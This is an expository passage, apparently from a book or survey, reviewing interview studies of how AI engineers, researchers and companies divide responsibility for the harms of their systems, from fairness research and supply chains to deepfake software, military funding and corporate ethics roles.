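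Boyd divides ethical sensitivity into three activities: recognising an issue, working out what it involves in the case at hand, and judging what to do. The engineers relied heavily on the datasheets for the second. Engineers who think that ethics is no part of their job would have little use for such a document, so this reliance suggests that some engineers miss ethical problems because they lack the facts that would reveal them. That may be one reason Lee and colleagues' observer heard no discussion of ethics in an engineering laboratory.

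The setting was artificial, however. A datasheet that explains how someone collected images of people's faces also prompts readers to think about consent, as an interviewer's question would. Thinking aloud may also make people more reflective than usual, though both groups did it. And the participants were doing an exercise, whereas an engineer who notices the same problem at work may have to delay a product to fix it.

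### When there is no time to do it properly

Fahimi and colleagues interviewed computer scientists who research fairness. Several wanted to involve social scientists or the people whom AI systems affect. But they spent much of their time applying for grants, keeping their staff employed and reading the many new papers in their field. One professor said, "The projects are just a funding tool, right?" Projects usually lasted three to five years, and researchers tended to leave studies with real users until the end or not do them at all.

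Fahimi and colleagues use the word "tinkering" for the ways researchers improvised. A professor in the Netherlands sent doctoral students with no formal training in ethnography to carry out "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations, each lasting several days. A researcher in Germany wanted to find out how users saw a system his team was designing, but finding and interviewing users would have taken too much work, so he asked his colleagues to stand in for them. The team therefore learned nothing from the people it was designing for, and computer scientists are probably among the people least likely to be confused by such a system.

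A professor in Belgium thought that fairness research should concentrate on accuracy, by correcting distortions caused by biased data, and leave "political" questions alone. His view separates technical questions from social ones in a field that exists because technical systems have social effects. One of his colleagues in Germany objected to treating fairness as just another machine learning problem.

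The Belgian professor's approach also had practical advantages. Fahimi and colleagues found that computer scientists at first showed little interest in fairness, and that work on datasets and accuracy helped to change that. Measures of fairness are easy to publish and compare, and companies can build them into their systems. But people may come to think that something is unfair only if these measures capture it.

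Cech traced engineers' lack of concern for the public to their beliefs. Fahimi and colleagues put more weight on time, money and what other computer scientists will accept as research. Their evidence is the interviewees' own accounts, and a lack of time is a more comfortable explanation to give than a lack of interest. Most of the interviewees were also collaborators on the European project through which the study was done.

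### Treating technical and ethical judgement together

Some engineers treat technical and moral judgement as one. In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews on anti-trafficking systems, held between October 2025 and February 2026, one participant worked for an organisation that had built a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that "somebody might be using it with an abuser looking over their shoulder". To protect users, the chatbot had no accounts, did not collect IP addresses, cleared a conversation after two hours without activity, and had a button for leaving quickly.

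Another team was building a screening tool for workers and considered adding photographs to help tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers left the photographs out because they judged that the danger to workers if the pictures reached the wrong people outweighed the benefit.

People who make both judgements together can still disagree. One participant, who investigated trafficking using data from the dark web and other sources, thought that putting data protection above everything else made it harder to stop exploitation, and collected as much data as possible. Another, who built tools for police and border agencies, accepted linking personal records but thought that identifying individuals made a system far riskier, and considered the resulting limits on investigations "completely justified for human rights".

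Others in the same study kept ethics apart from the technical work. One developer said ethics was a matter for the "applicator" of a technology, since its creator cannot know how people will use it. When asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, an investigator had nothing to add. People committed to a good cause can evidently still miss moral questions in their work.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that participants were better able to act on their concerns when they had time, when they had experience of more than one profession or contact with affected people, and when their role entitled them to refuse. The developer of the screening tool said the team could do fieldwork and revise its design because it had the "luxury of time" in a research institute. Another participant, working on a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people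 who would use it but lacked the money and contacts, and lost motivation.

These are participants' own accounts, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no survivors or workers who could say whether the designs protected them. People also can't tell from a finished system what its designers decided to leave out. An inspector could test the screening tool thoroughly without learning that the team had considered photographs, or why it rejected them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that developers record their concerns, their trade-offs and the alternatives they rejected, so that others can examine those choices.

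## Who engineers say is responsible

Engineers share many of the moral choices involved in building a model with employers, clients and users. When researchers ask who is responsible for the harm a system does, engineers usually name several of these parties and accept only part of the responsibility themselves.

### Clients, users and machines

Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and business. Many had worked in more than one sector. The interviewees' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software that monitors financial brokers. They knew about well-known failures, such as the fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, but were much less sure who should be held responsible for them.

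Participants first pointed to whoever set the terms of their work. One from government said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "nice to think about". One from business thought regulation helped chief executives act on moral grounds, because they could tell shareholders the law required it. Others trusted their employer. One described a "highly, highly ethical" company whose motto drove its operations, but could not remember what its letters stood for.

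Participants also deferred to clients. Orr and Davis use the term for anyone who commissions the work without doing the technical part, including senior executives and research funders. One participant said their firm advised its clients and refused to break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client".

Participants kept some responsibility for themselves because clients could not do the technical work. One academic said that someone always tells you "what to do, not how to do it". Orr and Davis call practitioners "constrained autonomous agents" because other people set the goals and practitioners decide how to reach them.

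How engineers build a model can matter as much as its goal, for example when they choose the cut-off for a medical screening model. One participant admitted that engineers often make such trade-offs "naively", relying on their own experience. Another said that accountability never came up with clients, because clients "don't understand what they don't understand". If that is right, clients have not really made some of the decisions that engineers attribute to them.

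Participants thought that much of the responsibility for a system passed to its users once it was in use. One compared a technology supplier to someone who makes a gun for a soldier: "you just did your job and you made the tool". Another hoped that people would stop dealing with companies they could not trust. But people can punish a company this way only if they can choose whether to deal with it, and prisoners whose parole depends on a risk score don't have that choice.

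Some participants also assigned responsibility to the machines, which can develop in ways their makers did not foresee. One imagined a medical system making a fatal mistake. The team would explain that its safety analysis had missed the fault because the system was so complicated, not because the team had been negligent. That explanation can also be read as accepting accountability, since the team says what it did and others can check whether the analysis was good enough.

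### Leaving the last check to users

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, found a similar reliance on users in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. They interviewed six people at five companies, which ranged from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six said that it was useful to take ethics into account, but that their development practices did not do so.

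The respondents thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and some believed that purely digital systems, such as business intelligence software, could not directly cause harm. The respondent who worked on medical AI felt the most personal responsibility. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers tended to overlook social and emotional harms, as well as effects that appear only when many systems are in use. For instance, drivers might behave differently around self-driving cars and so cause the cars to make errors.

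Respondents placed the main responsibility on users. They expected a doctor, for example, to judge the system's advice before acting on it. Yet they also thought users had little need to know how the systems worked. One respondent, whose software made suggestions to paper-mill staff, said the staff "don't really know what happens inside the system" and did not need to.

The two views can be consistent, although Vakkuri and colleagues see a tension between them. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against a patient's symptoms without understanding the software, but needs time to check and some idea of how often and in which cases the software is wrong. A designer at the consultancy recognised this problem and wondered how to warn users that the information was uncertain, but had not really spoken to any users.

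The respondents did more to prevent harm than their answers about ethics suggest. The healthcare company removed functions to make its system more predictable, and the designer at the consultancy tried to ensure that even wrong decisions would do no harm. As in the engineering laboratory that Lee and colleagues observed, they may have been protecting users without calling it ethics, but six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

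Practitioners who work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have given similar answers more recently. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports that most of them talked about legal standards, company policy or business practice, although the researchers had expected them to reason from values such as fairness. Some regarded AI tools as neutral and held the user responsible.

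### What developers say they can stop

Fewer researchers have asked developers how much power they have. In 2022 Tricia Griffin interviewed 40 developers from several continents, 19 of them women, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. In *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024), she, Brian Green and Jos Welie report that 27 had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model in the previous five years. When Griffin asked where they went for help, or would go, 15 named colleagues and nine said there was nowhere. Only one mentioned the people the system affected, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

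Griffin also asked the developers whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system from use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said yes, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said no. She did not ask the other three. When she asked what developers in their position ought to be able to do, 16 said they should be able to act directly, while 18 thought it was enough to raise the matter with someone more senior. They generally expected more of senior developers than of junior ones, and thought they had more authority before a system's release than after it.

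Seven of the 40 respondents pointed to cases in which developers had stopped a project on ethical grounds. These answers make it hard to describe developers as simply powerless, though being allowed to pause a project helps little if a developer is afraid to do it.

Four others knew what they ought to do but could not do it, and three of them left the team or the company as a result. One developer had worked on a model that set credit limits for people with no borrowing history and noticed that it gave women much lower limits than men. When the developer reported this, a manager replied, "it is what it is". The developer concluded that staff were not supposed to mention such things: "You just say, 'It's the algorithm.'" Blaming the algorithm was in this case the company's excuse, since the developer had reported the problem.

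### Awareness without power

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) conclude in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* that engineers usually know about ethical problems but can't act on them. They interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. A University of Manchester announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), also lists semiconductor manufacturing but does not give the number of people interviewed.

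Vlasceanu and colleagues call the common pattern "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and report that it held for every participant, whatever their experience, employer or speciality. They give five causes:

- Engineers who work on the inner layers of a system are far from the people who use it.
- Tools and checklists take the place of ethical judgement.
- Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
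- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' ethical motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

Not all of these causes limit an engineer's power to act. A gradual loss of motivation, for example, makes the engineer care less. The last cause is a lack of skill, which training might partly remedy, although Vlasceanu and colleagues say that more ethics training will not fix the problem. They presumably mean that training does little for someone whose employer rewards the opposite behaviour. That is plausible, but training could still help even if it is not enough on its own.

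Their finding also seems to conflict with Griffin's, since almost half of the developers who answered her question said they could pause a project. The two studies may be about different kinds of power. A developer may be able to halt work for an investigation but be unable to get a safeguard built a week before a deadline. Vlasceanu also told the University of Manchester that engineers who raise concerns suffer professionally, so some may be afraid to use the authority they have.

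One participant thought that engineers' concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised". A company can't refuse a request that nobody makes, so some of the powerlessness engineers describe is a prediction about what would happen if they spoke up, which limits what these interviews can prove. The prediction may still be sound, since an engineer who has seen a colleague lose a promotion for objecting has good reason to keep quiet.

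Companies can also limit what engineers achieve without refusing anything outright. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, found that ethical review was clearly visible but had limited influence on how the organisations developed and released AI under competitive pressure. This was due mainly to structural causes and less to explicit suppression.

### Excuses or real limits

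*Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that developers remain moral agents whatever their employers expect of them. AI companies depend on developers but do not treat them as people with moral responsibilities, which lets developers stop thinking about what they do. The paper draws on the philosophers Arthur Applbaum and Alasdair MacIntyre. Applbaum asks whether an adversary role, such as that of a lawyer who argues for a client regardless of the merits, can justify conduct that would otherwise be wrong. MacIntyre thought that moral agents must understand themselves as more than the roles they occupy. If these ideas apply to developers, "I was only doing my job" is not a sufficient defence, and neither is the fact that hundreds of other people contributed.

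Griffin makes a more limited demand in an interview with Maastricht University, *AI's moral architects*. She would leave legal responsibility with the companies that use the systems, but expects developers to account for their own choices. Her example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Someone had programmed it to do so, but the public debate never included the developers.

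This demand is reasonable even for engineers with little power. An engineer who did not choose the goal can still explain how the model works, which faults the team knew about, and what the team told the client. One party's responsibility also does not reduce another's. A client who uses a model harmfully is to blame for that, but the engineer may still be to blame for hiding a fault.

On the other hand, people usually deserve blame only for what they could have controlled and foreseen, and an engineer who builds one component may be able to do neither. Engineers who object have few good options. Griffin mentions leaving, whistleblowing, which often ends a career, and "malicious compliance", such as telling a manager that an unethical request is technically impossible. That lie works only because the manager cannot check it, so engineers do have some power, but it is a lot to ask people to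 lie to their employers or give up their careers.

The two sides have a good deal in common. *Excuses, excuses* accepts that developers often work in unsupportive places and have no strong professional community to examine their ethical choices. It also finds evidence that developers already see themselves as responsible for more than their role. The remaining disagreement is about how much engineers could do within these limits, and that depends on what happened in each case. The same statement may be true of one project and an excuse on another:

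| What the engineer says | Accurate if | An excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| "The client decided." | The engineer explained the options and their likely errors, and the client chose. | The client saw a single accuracy figure. |
| "Users should check the output." | Users know when the system tends to fail and have time to check. | The engineer knows that users have no time to check. |
| "Nobody could have foreseen it." | The team tested carefully and still missed the fault. | The team knew of the risk or skipped an obvious test. |
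| "I had no authority." | The engineer asked, or had good reason to expect refusal. | The engineer could safely have asked but didn't. |

Interviews mostly supply the first column. To fill in the others, researchers would need project records, accounts from managers and clients, or long observation.

Researchers could also compare engineers who have different amounts of power. If a lack of power explains engineers' answers, those who can delay a release should accept more responsibility and use their authority more often. The team leaders in Lee and colleagues' laboratory ran projects and still stressed how little engineers can do, but six people are too few to settle the question.

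An experiment would be more convincing. A company could give randomly chosen teams the authority to delay a release and time to investigate, then count how many serious problems each team found and fixed. If these teams did much better than the others, a lack of authority or time had been holding engineers back. If they did no better, the engineers may not have recognised the problems, or may not have considered them their responsibility. Boyd's experiment with datasheets suggests that a lack of information is part of the explanation.

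Cases in which engineers could act responsibly with almost no effort or risk may be the most informative. An engineer needs no special authority to tell a client how many patients a model misses. If engineers regularly leave out such facts when nobody has discouraged them from speaking, a lack of power can't be the reason.

On the present evidence, engineers' claims of powerlessness are most believable when they concern a system's purpose, deadline or eventual use. They are less believable for technical choices that nobody else in the company understands, because the engineer may be the only person able to make or explain those choices.

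### Code written by AI

Engineers could also hold coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, responsible. An engineer may now approve code without having written or even read it. Several studies from 2026 examine whether people still feel responsible for such code, though they mostly concern programming in general, not machine learning.

*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) studied 30 participants. According to a summary in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), as the AI contributed more to the code, participants felt less ownership of it and gave the AI more of the credit, but their willingness to be accountable for software in real use stayed fairly stable. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) likewise regarded responsibility as a human duty, and thought a product belonged to the people who had the idea and guided the work, regardless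 of who wrote the code.

People may also hold both the AI and themselves responsible. In an earlier company survey, *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024), 96.2 per cent of respondents thought the assistant had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 89.2 per cent thought they had one themselves.

Experienced developers can be stricter still. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses the views of four prominent practitioners, all of whom hold the human responsible for the result. One, Armin Ronacher, accepts responsibility for every line. Another complains of junior engineers who send colleagues huge, untested changes and expect the reviewers to deal with the rest. The four have reputations to protect, however, and may not be typical.

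Feeling responsible doesn't ensure that people check the code. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of 33 students who used coding agents, 17 felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of those 17 could not have modified it without the agent. The median student read 30 per cent of the generated code before adding it to the project, and 15 students read a fifth or less. Professionals may read more, but the study shows that people can feel responsible for code they don't understand.

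AI may also leave individuals with more responsibility. The engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) shared accountability with their team when colleagues reviewed their code. When a language model reviewed it, they relied on their own professional standards and felt solely responsible for checking its suggestions. Companies that sell coding tools encourage this arrangement through their terms of service. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), these terms give developers ownership of the output but also make them accountable for verifying it, even as agents do more of the work on their own.

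Critics suspected the engineers in the older interviews of accepting too little responsibility, but engineers who approve AI-written code may accept more than their control over it justifies. Camargo cites M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the risk that people blame whoever was nearest to a failure, even if that person had little control. He imagines a developer who glances at a change written by a language model and approves it. The change contains a division by zero, the program fails, and a student can't enrol at a university. The model produced the faulty line, but the developer's feeling of ownership doesn't settle who should have caught it or who must get the student enrolled, which are separate questions.

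These studies deal with defects, ownership and copyright more than discrimination or other harm to the public, and they mostly record what people feel before anything goes wrong. No study from 2026 appears to follow machine learning engineers after AI-written code has harmed someone. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* calls for research on how people negotiate responsibility after failures, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes testing whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when working with coding agents. If developers do notice fewer, they could go on accepting responsibility for their code while overlooking more of the harm it might cause.

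## How modular software divides responsibility

Programmers build large programs from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. They therefore relied on code they had not read long before AI wrote any of it. Modularity applies the abstraction that students learn, and it gives engineers a respectable reason not to ask how their work is used.

### Why programmers hide the inside of a part

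In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) explained the idea with a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, rearranges the words, sorts the results alphabetically and prints them. The obvious division, with one module for each step, makes every module depend on how the computer stores the lines, so a programmer who changes the storage has to change them all.

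Parnas proposed giving storage its own module. When another module needs the third letter of a word, it calls the storage module to get it. Only one programmer has to know how the storage works, and that programmer can change it without telling anyone. Parnas called this "information hiding".

One benefit Parnas expected from modular design was that separate groups could work "with little need for communication". He defined a module as "a responsibility assignment", by which he meant a piece of programming work. Moral responsibility can easily end up divided the same way. A good storage module works for any program that calls it, so it is a sign of good design that its programmers don't need to know whether it stores an index of books or of political suspects.

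Machine learning fits this scheme badly. A model that detects people may work well on photographs of city streets and fail at a power plant at night. The next engineer therefore needs to know what is inside the model, including which photographs it was trained on.

### Three engineers along the chain

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, most of them for about an hour. The interviewees included four researchers at three universities, seven contributors to six open source projects, and employees of eight companies, which ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff.

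The interviewees pictured AI development as a supply chain that starts with general research and ends with a finished product. They thought engineers gain control over harm towards the end, as the range of possible uses narrows. Three of them had jobs much like those involved in developing the camera that watches a power plant's perimeter, though Widder and Nafus did not follow a single system through the whole chain.

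An academic at the start of the chain had developed a procedure for making models more accurate. He said its uses were "potentially endless". When asked whether any of them would concern him, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. Another comment from this end of the chain compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe. If a buyer turns the pipe into gun barrels, the engineer doesn't know how to stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

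The comparison is fair when it comes to blame for a shooting. Widder and Nafus object that the academic overlooks his own contribution, since a procedure that improves any model also improves harmful ones. That is true, but it improves beneficial ones too, so the objection does not show what he should have done differently. It is more useful to ask what he is best placed to check, such as whether his procedure raises average accuracy by doing worse on small groups. Many later models may inherit that fault, and he can test for it without knowing who will use them.

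The machine translation engineer worked in the middle of the chain and left bias to the next engineer and the client. People interested in his work cared more about speed and accuracy figures than about what the translations meant, and he doubted that anyone would try to prove the translations biased. He said that the data "was taken from official available sources", as if nobody had chosen it. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice in this way for decisions they could have made differently.

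The third engineer was technical lead at a company that built virtual reality services for defence clients. He worked close to the finished product, where its uses were easiest to see, but he left it to his colleagues to consider them. His company vetted its customers, and programme managers dealt with them, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company was improving its process so that he would not have to talk to customers at all. He also worried about the company's headset supplier, Facebook, which he did not trust.

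Each of the three makes a reasonable assumption about someone else, but apparently none of them checks it. The translation engineer expects the client to look for bias, and the client may well assume that a large company has already done so.

### How not knowing becomes good practice

Other participants applied the same division to questions about ethics. One, whose job was to talk to customers, thought he might complete his company's ethics assessments better than the engineers who usually did, but said it was "not my role". One team struggled with a privacy questionnaire because only the IT department knew how the company secured its storage. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machines worked, so he could not judge the limits of his data.

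Participants also cited growth as a reason for not knowing how their software was used. One knew all his clients and was confident that none did harm, but he expected to lose track of them once his company released its software publicly and had perhaps 10,000 clients. The virtual reality lead said that meeting customers in person "doesn't scale". Scale is a better excuse for the maker of a free download, who often doesn't know who the users are, than for a company that bills thousands of customers and could ask them how they use the product.

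Bias and privacy received more attention than other concerns. Laws and news stories had made them familiar, and engineers could treat them as technical tasks. One participant, who did AI research for the military, worried more about measurable bias in weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at. Teams often passed the remaining ethics work to people with lower status. For example, a contractor wrote one team's first model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits.

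Widder and Nafus accept that profit also encourages this behaviour. Modularity can't be the whole explanation, because carmakers also buy parts from many suppliers but can still trace a faulty brake and recall the cars. AI developers have fewer established ways of passing information about harm along the supply chain.

### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus take their alternative from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked inside a multinational company for twenty years. In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) accepted that nobody in such a company is individually answerable for what everyone produces together, but she did not think this excused anyone. Designers tend to talk as if they stood outside the world they are changing, which she called "design from nowhere". They are also so absorbed in their own profession and company that they rarely meet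 anyone who might challenge them.

Located accountability means that people are answerable from their particular position and through their actual working relations. Each person is responsible for what they can see from there, even if they can't see the whole system or control the outcome. Suchman thought that developers' belief in such control was an illusion, and that they should keep asking how to proceed responsibly from their own position.

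Suchman's own example is a law firm where her team was designing software to help staff code documents for a database. She saw that the coding took judgement, though the lawyers described it as mindless. Then the firm's director of technology told the team that managers were considering sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the coding supervisor. The team kept the secret, but they told the supervisor that they were reporting to management, went over their account of her department with her, and used the report to explain how much skill the work required. Suchman did not expect the report to decide whether the work would be sent abroad.

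One could argue that they owed the supervisor a warning. Located accountability directs attention to what people in a given position can do, but it does not settle how much is enough. Applied to the power plant's camera, it might produce duties like these:

| Position | What this person can find out | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher | Whether the method works worse for some groups | Publish the results for each group |
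| Open source developer | Which photographs the model learned from | Describe them and list known faults |
| Contractor | How well the camera works on site at night | Tell the plant how often it misses people or raises false alarms |
| Plant manager | What the guards do when an alarm sounds | Make them check before they act |

None of these duties requires anyone to foresee every use. Each does require somebody further along to read what the previous person wrote.

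### What reconnects engineers to consequences

Widder and Nafus also found engineers who thought about the people affected by their work, usually because something other than the code connected them to those people. One team was developing software that lets people scan their bodies and track changes over time. Its members met to imagine how users might have a bad experience, scanned their own bodies and told one another how it felt. The participant who described this credited trust within the team more than anything the company had done. The team members' reactions may differ from customers', but being scanned probably taught them things that a checklist would not.

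Knowing customers by name also helped. One company offered its software both as an open download and through email sign-up, and a participant preferred sign-up because it told the company who its users were and how to contact them.

Reputation also gave companies a reason to care how customers used their software. One company cancelled a customer's contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically. A participant explained that bad publicity affects profits, which makes owners act. However, this protects people only from harms that become public, and a company can also protect its reputation by keeping harms secret.

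When one participant told friends and family that he worked in AI, they asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones. He wondered how much he was involved, but felt he could not deny it, since armies do use AI for that. Another participant wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose.

The clearest case of engineers acting on such concerns involved garment workers. A client asked a team that often built automatic quality control systems to track workers' movements, which the client called "object tracking". One engineer watched the videos the client had supplied to train the model and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record a worker on a break as doing nothing. Nobody on the team really wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client lost interest.

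She learned what the project meant by looking at the data, a task other engineers might have left to somebody else. The team probably avoided a confrontation by stalling, but the client may never have learned of the objection and could have gone to another supplier. Widder and Nafus find it striking that well-paid experts felt they had to resist this way.

### Three ways to change the chain

Widder and Nafus make three proposals. The most modest is to keep software modular and improve the documentation that comes with each module. Companies would pass along a model card, each adding what it had learned about the model's flaws, and managers would decide who writes which section. This is easy to adopt because it doesn't challenge anyone's idea of good engineering. But people will record only what they are willing to say officially, and those harmed by the system can't add anything because they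 aren't part of the supply chain.

The second proposal is to strengthen the connections between companies. Buyers could ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it were fairly paid, and could write these obligations into contracts. Buyers of physical goods often ask similar questions. Engineers could also make harmful uses harder. One participant's team removed tools that made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into face recognition (identifying whose face it is). This slows misuse but doesn't prevent it, because anyone with enough skill could still train a face recognition model. Some suppliers have reasons to hide problems. Widder and Nafus cite a study in which AI entrepreneurs had to conceal their ethics work from investors.

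The most radical proposal is to give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. One example is Mary Gray's work with community health workers in North Carolina, which included 19 months of weekly meetings and produced a patient intake form. A system built this way is more likely to suit the people it serves. But the process is slow, and investors will complain that the system can't grow. Its builders also still need general-purpose tools made by strangers.

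Widder and Nafus did not test any of these proposals. The second looks the most practical for commercial AI, because a customer who asks difficult questions can switch to another supplier. The third makes more sense for a public service with a known community of users.

### Open source developers and deepfakes

Contracts are little help to open source developers, who give their code to strangers. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people, all men, from a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's likeness replaces another's. A 2019 study found that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent. The researchers chose the project because it publicly opposed such uses, so its members had probably thought about ethics more than most deepfake developers.

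The leaders said they could not control what people did with the software, because its licence guarantees "Freedom 0", the right to run a program for any purpose. One leader who lamented this had helped choose the licence. He was right that he could no longer control how the software was used, since changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors, but he left out his own part in choosing it.

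Some members compared the software to Photoshop or to paint, and said only the user was to blame for misuse. Others thought deepfakes were inevitable, since rival projects would continue if theirs stopped. They also expected any built-in filter to fail, because someone would copy the code, remove the filter and attract users to a community with no rules. In a response to the study, Coraline Ada Ehmke asks whether such arguments are "comforting fictions".

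The argument about copying shows only that a filter would not stop everyone. One participant thought it would still stop many people, because most who want to make pornography do not care how the software works. The leaders themselves relied on a similar obstacle when they refused to help anyone who asked about making pornography and banned them from the project's forums. Beginners found the software difficult, so withholding help could deter them.

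One leader's account shows that engineers can also choose not to know how people use their software. The program sent him reports when it crashed, and these sometimes revealed that a user was making pornography. He tried not to read those details. He admitted that one could argue for banning such users, but he wanted the reports so he could improve the software.

Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faults in the code from harms caused by its use. Open source is good at exposing the first kind because anyone can inspect the code. One participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a rival closed-source application. But inspecting the code does not reveal how people use it, and fixing faults makes a deepfake program better for every purpose, including abuse.

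Pressure from companies further along the chain had some effect. Google removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted the code, put it behind a login page. One leader said the project wrote its public statements on ethics in response to such measures. Companies that sell AI directly have more control over how it is used. The deepfake developers had no contract to end, whereas Google could decline to renew one with the Pentagon after staff protested.

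### Military money and basic research

University researchers can keep a similar distance from the uses of their work by calling it basic research, meaning research with no specific application in mind. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined 7,187 US Department of Defense calls for research grant applications from 2007 to 2023, searching them by computer and reading a selection closely.

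Many of the calls for basic research describe military uses. A 2024 fellowship invites "blue sky" proposals but requires them to relate to long-term national security. It suggests that research on neural activity could help connect soldiers with AI agents. Another call, from an Army programme for historically Black colleges, mentions remote sensing that could help artillery find targets. Applicants who want the money have a reason to think about such uses, but they can still describe their work as basic.

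At Carnegie Mellon University, 42 per cent of research funding comes from the Department of Defense. In a debate there about the ethics of this funding, "non-weapons" research included Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university had not built any weapons onto it. This classification treats the vehicle and any weapons added to it as separate modules, and makes the university responsible only for the vehicle.

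Widder and colleagues analysed calls for proposals but did not interview the researchers who answered them. The calls show what the department hoped to fund, but not what applicants believed or did. A mathematician might add a sentence about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the same work as before. Others may think national defence is a good cause, in which case they would not be avoiding the moral question.

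Parnas is a counter-example to the idea that modular thinking makes people ignore the whole. The Pentagon's research agency had supported his 1971 report on dividing programs into modules. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He resigned within weeks and told the Los Angeles Times that the research would fail (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). He had advised the military for more than a decade, so he was not objecting to military work in general. His own account, *SDI* (1988), is subtitled "A Violation of Professional Responsibility".

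Modular design evidently does not stop an engineer from judging a whole system. But Parnas was a professor, and the panel had asked for his advice on the system's computing problems. An engineer who writes one module and needs the salary knows less about the system and has more to lose.

### Whether general-purpose models change the chain

Widder and Nafus wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT can become a component in thousands of products. Such models can also lengthen the chain between the engineers who train them and the people who rely on them. One company may adapt the model, another may build an application with it, and a hospital may buy that application before a patient relies on its advice.

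They can also concentrate control. If the company that trained the model runs it on its own servers, every request passes through them, and the company can refuse some requests or close a customer's account. A participant in the deepfake study made the same point about face-swapping services that process pictures on a server and can filter out nudity. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of this control and is then in much the same position as the deepfake developers.

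When a model runs on its maker's servers, its engineers are furthest from the patient but can change how every product built on it behaves. The hospital, which is closest to the patient, may be unable to inspect the model. This does not fit the interviewees' view that control grows as the software's uses narrow.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* describes terms of service that leave checking to the developer, which suggests that responsibility does not always fall to whoever has control. This evidence from 2026 is indirect, and the study did not measure how much control the model companies keep.

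One of Widder and Nafus's participants thought that big companies with the resources to do research should be aware of its unintended effects and "must be held responsible" for them. By that standard, a firm's responsibility would depend less on its distance from the user than on its ability to find out what its model does, and the few firms that can afford to train the largest models would have the weakest excuse for not knowing.

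## How companies make ethics a separate job

Many large technology companies began hiring people to study how their models affect people around 2018, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. Engineers who have doubts about a project can consult these colleagues, but they can also leave it to them to deal with those doubts.

### What an ethics owner does

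Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call people with such jobs "ethics owners". To "own" a project in a technology company is to oversee it across departments, usually without bearing sole responsibility for it. Moss, the anthropologist who worked at Over the Horizon, and his co-authors drew on their earlier fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and the other two were outspoken employees with no staff of their own.

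One ethics owner with decades of experience in engineering and management worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. She gave talks at industry conferences, ran workshops for ethics owners from other companies and reviewed her own company's products. She turned the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for deciding which customers to refuse. Metcalf and colleagues found it remarkable that a profit-seeking company paid someone who spent so much time criticising its industry.

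Companies did not know where to place ethics owners. Ethics overlaps with the work of lawyers, safety staff, content moderators and product designers, and interviewees were unsure which executive an ethics owner should report to. The job tended to cover whatever no other department was doing. This makes it easy to create, because no department has to give up any of its responsibilities, but it gives the ethics owner little say over what the other departments already do.

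### Three beliefs that narrow the job

Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in the industry limit what ethics owners try to do. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its ethics owner discovers that the software gives low rankings to people who took time off to raise children.

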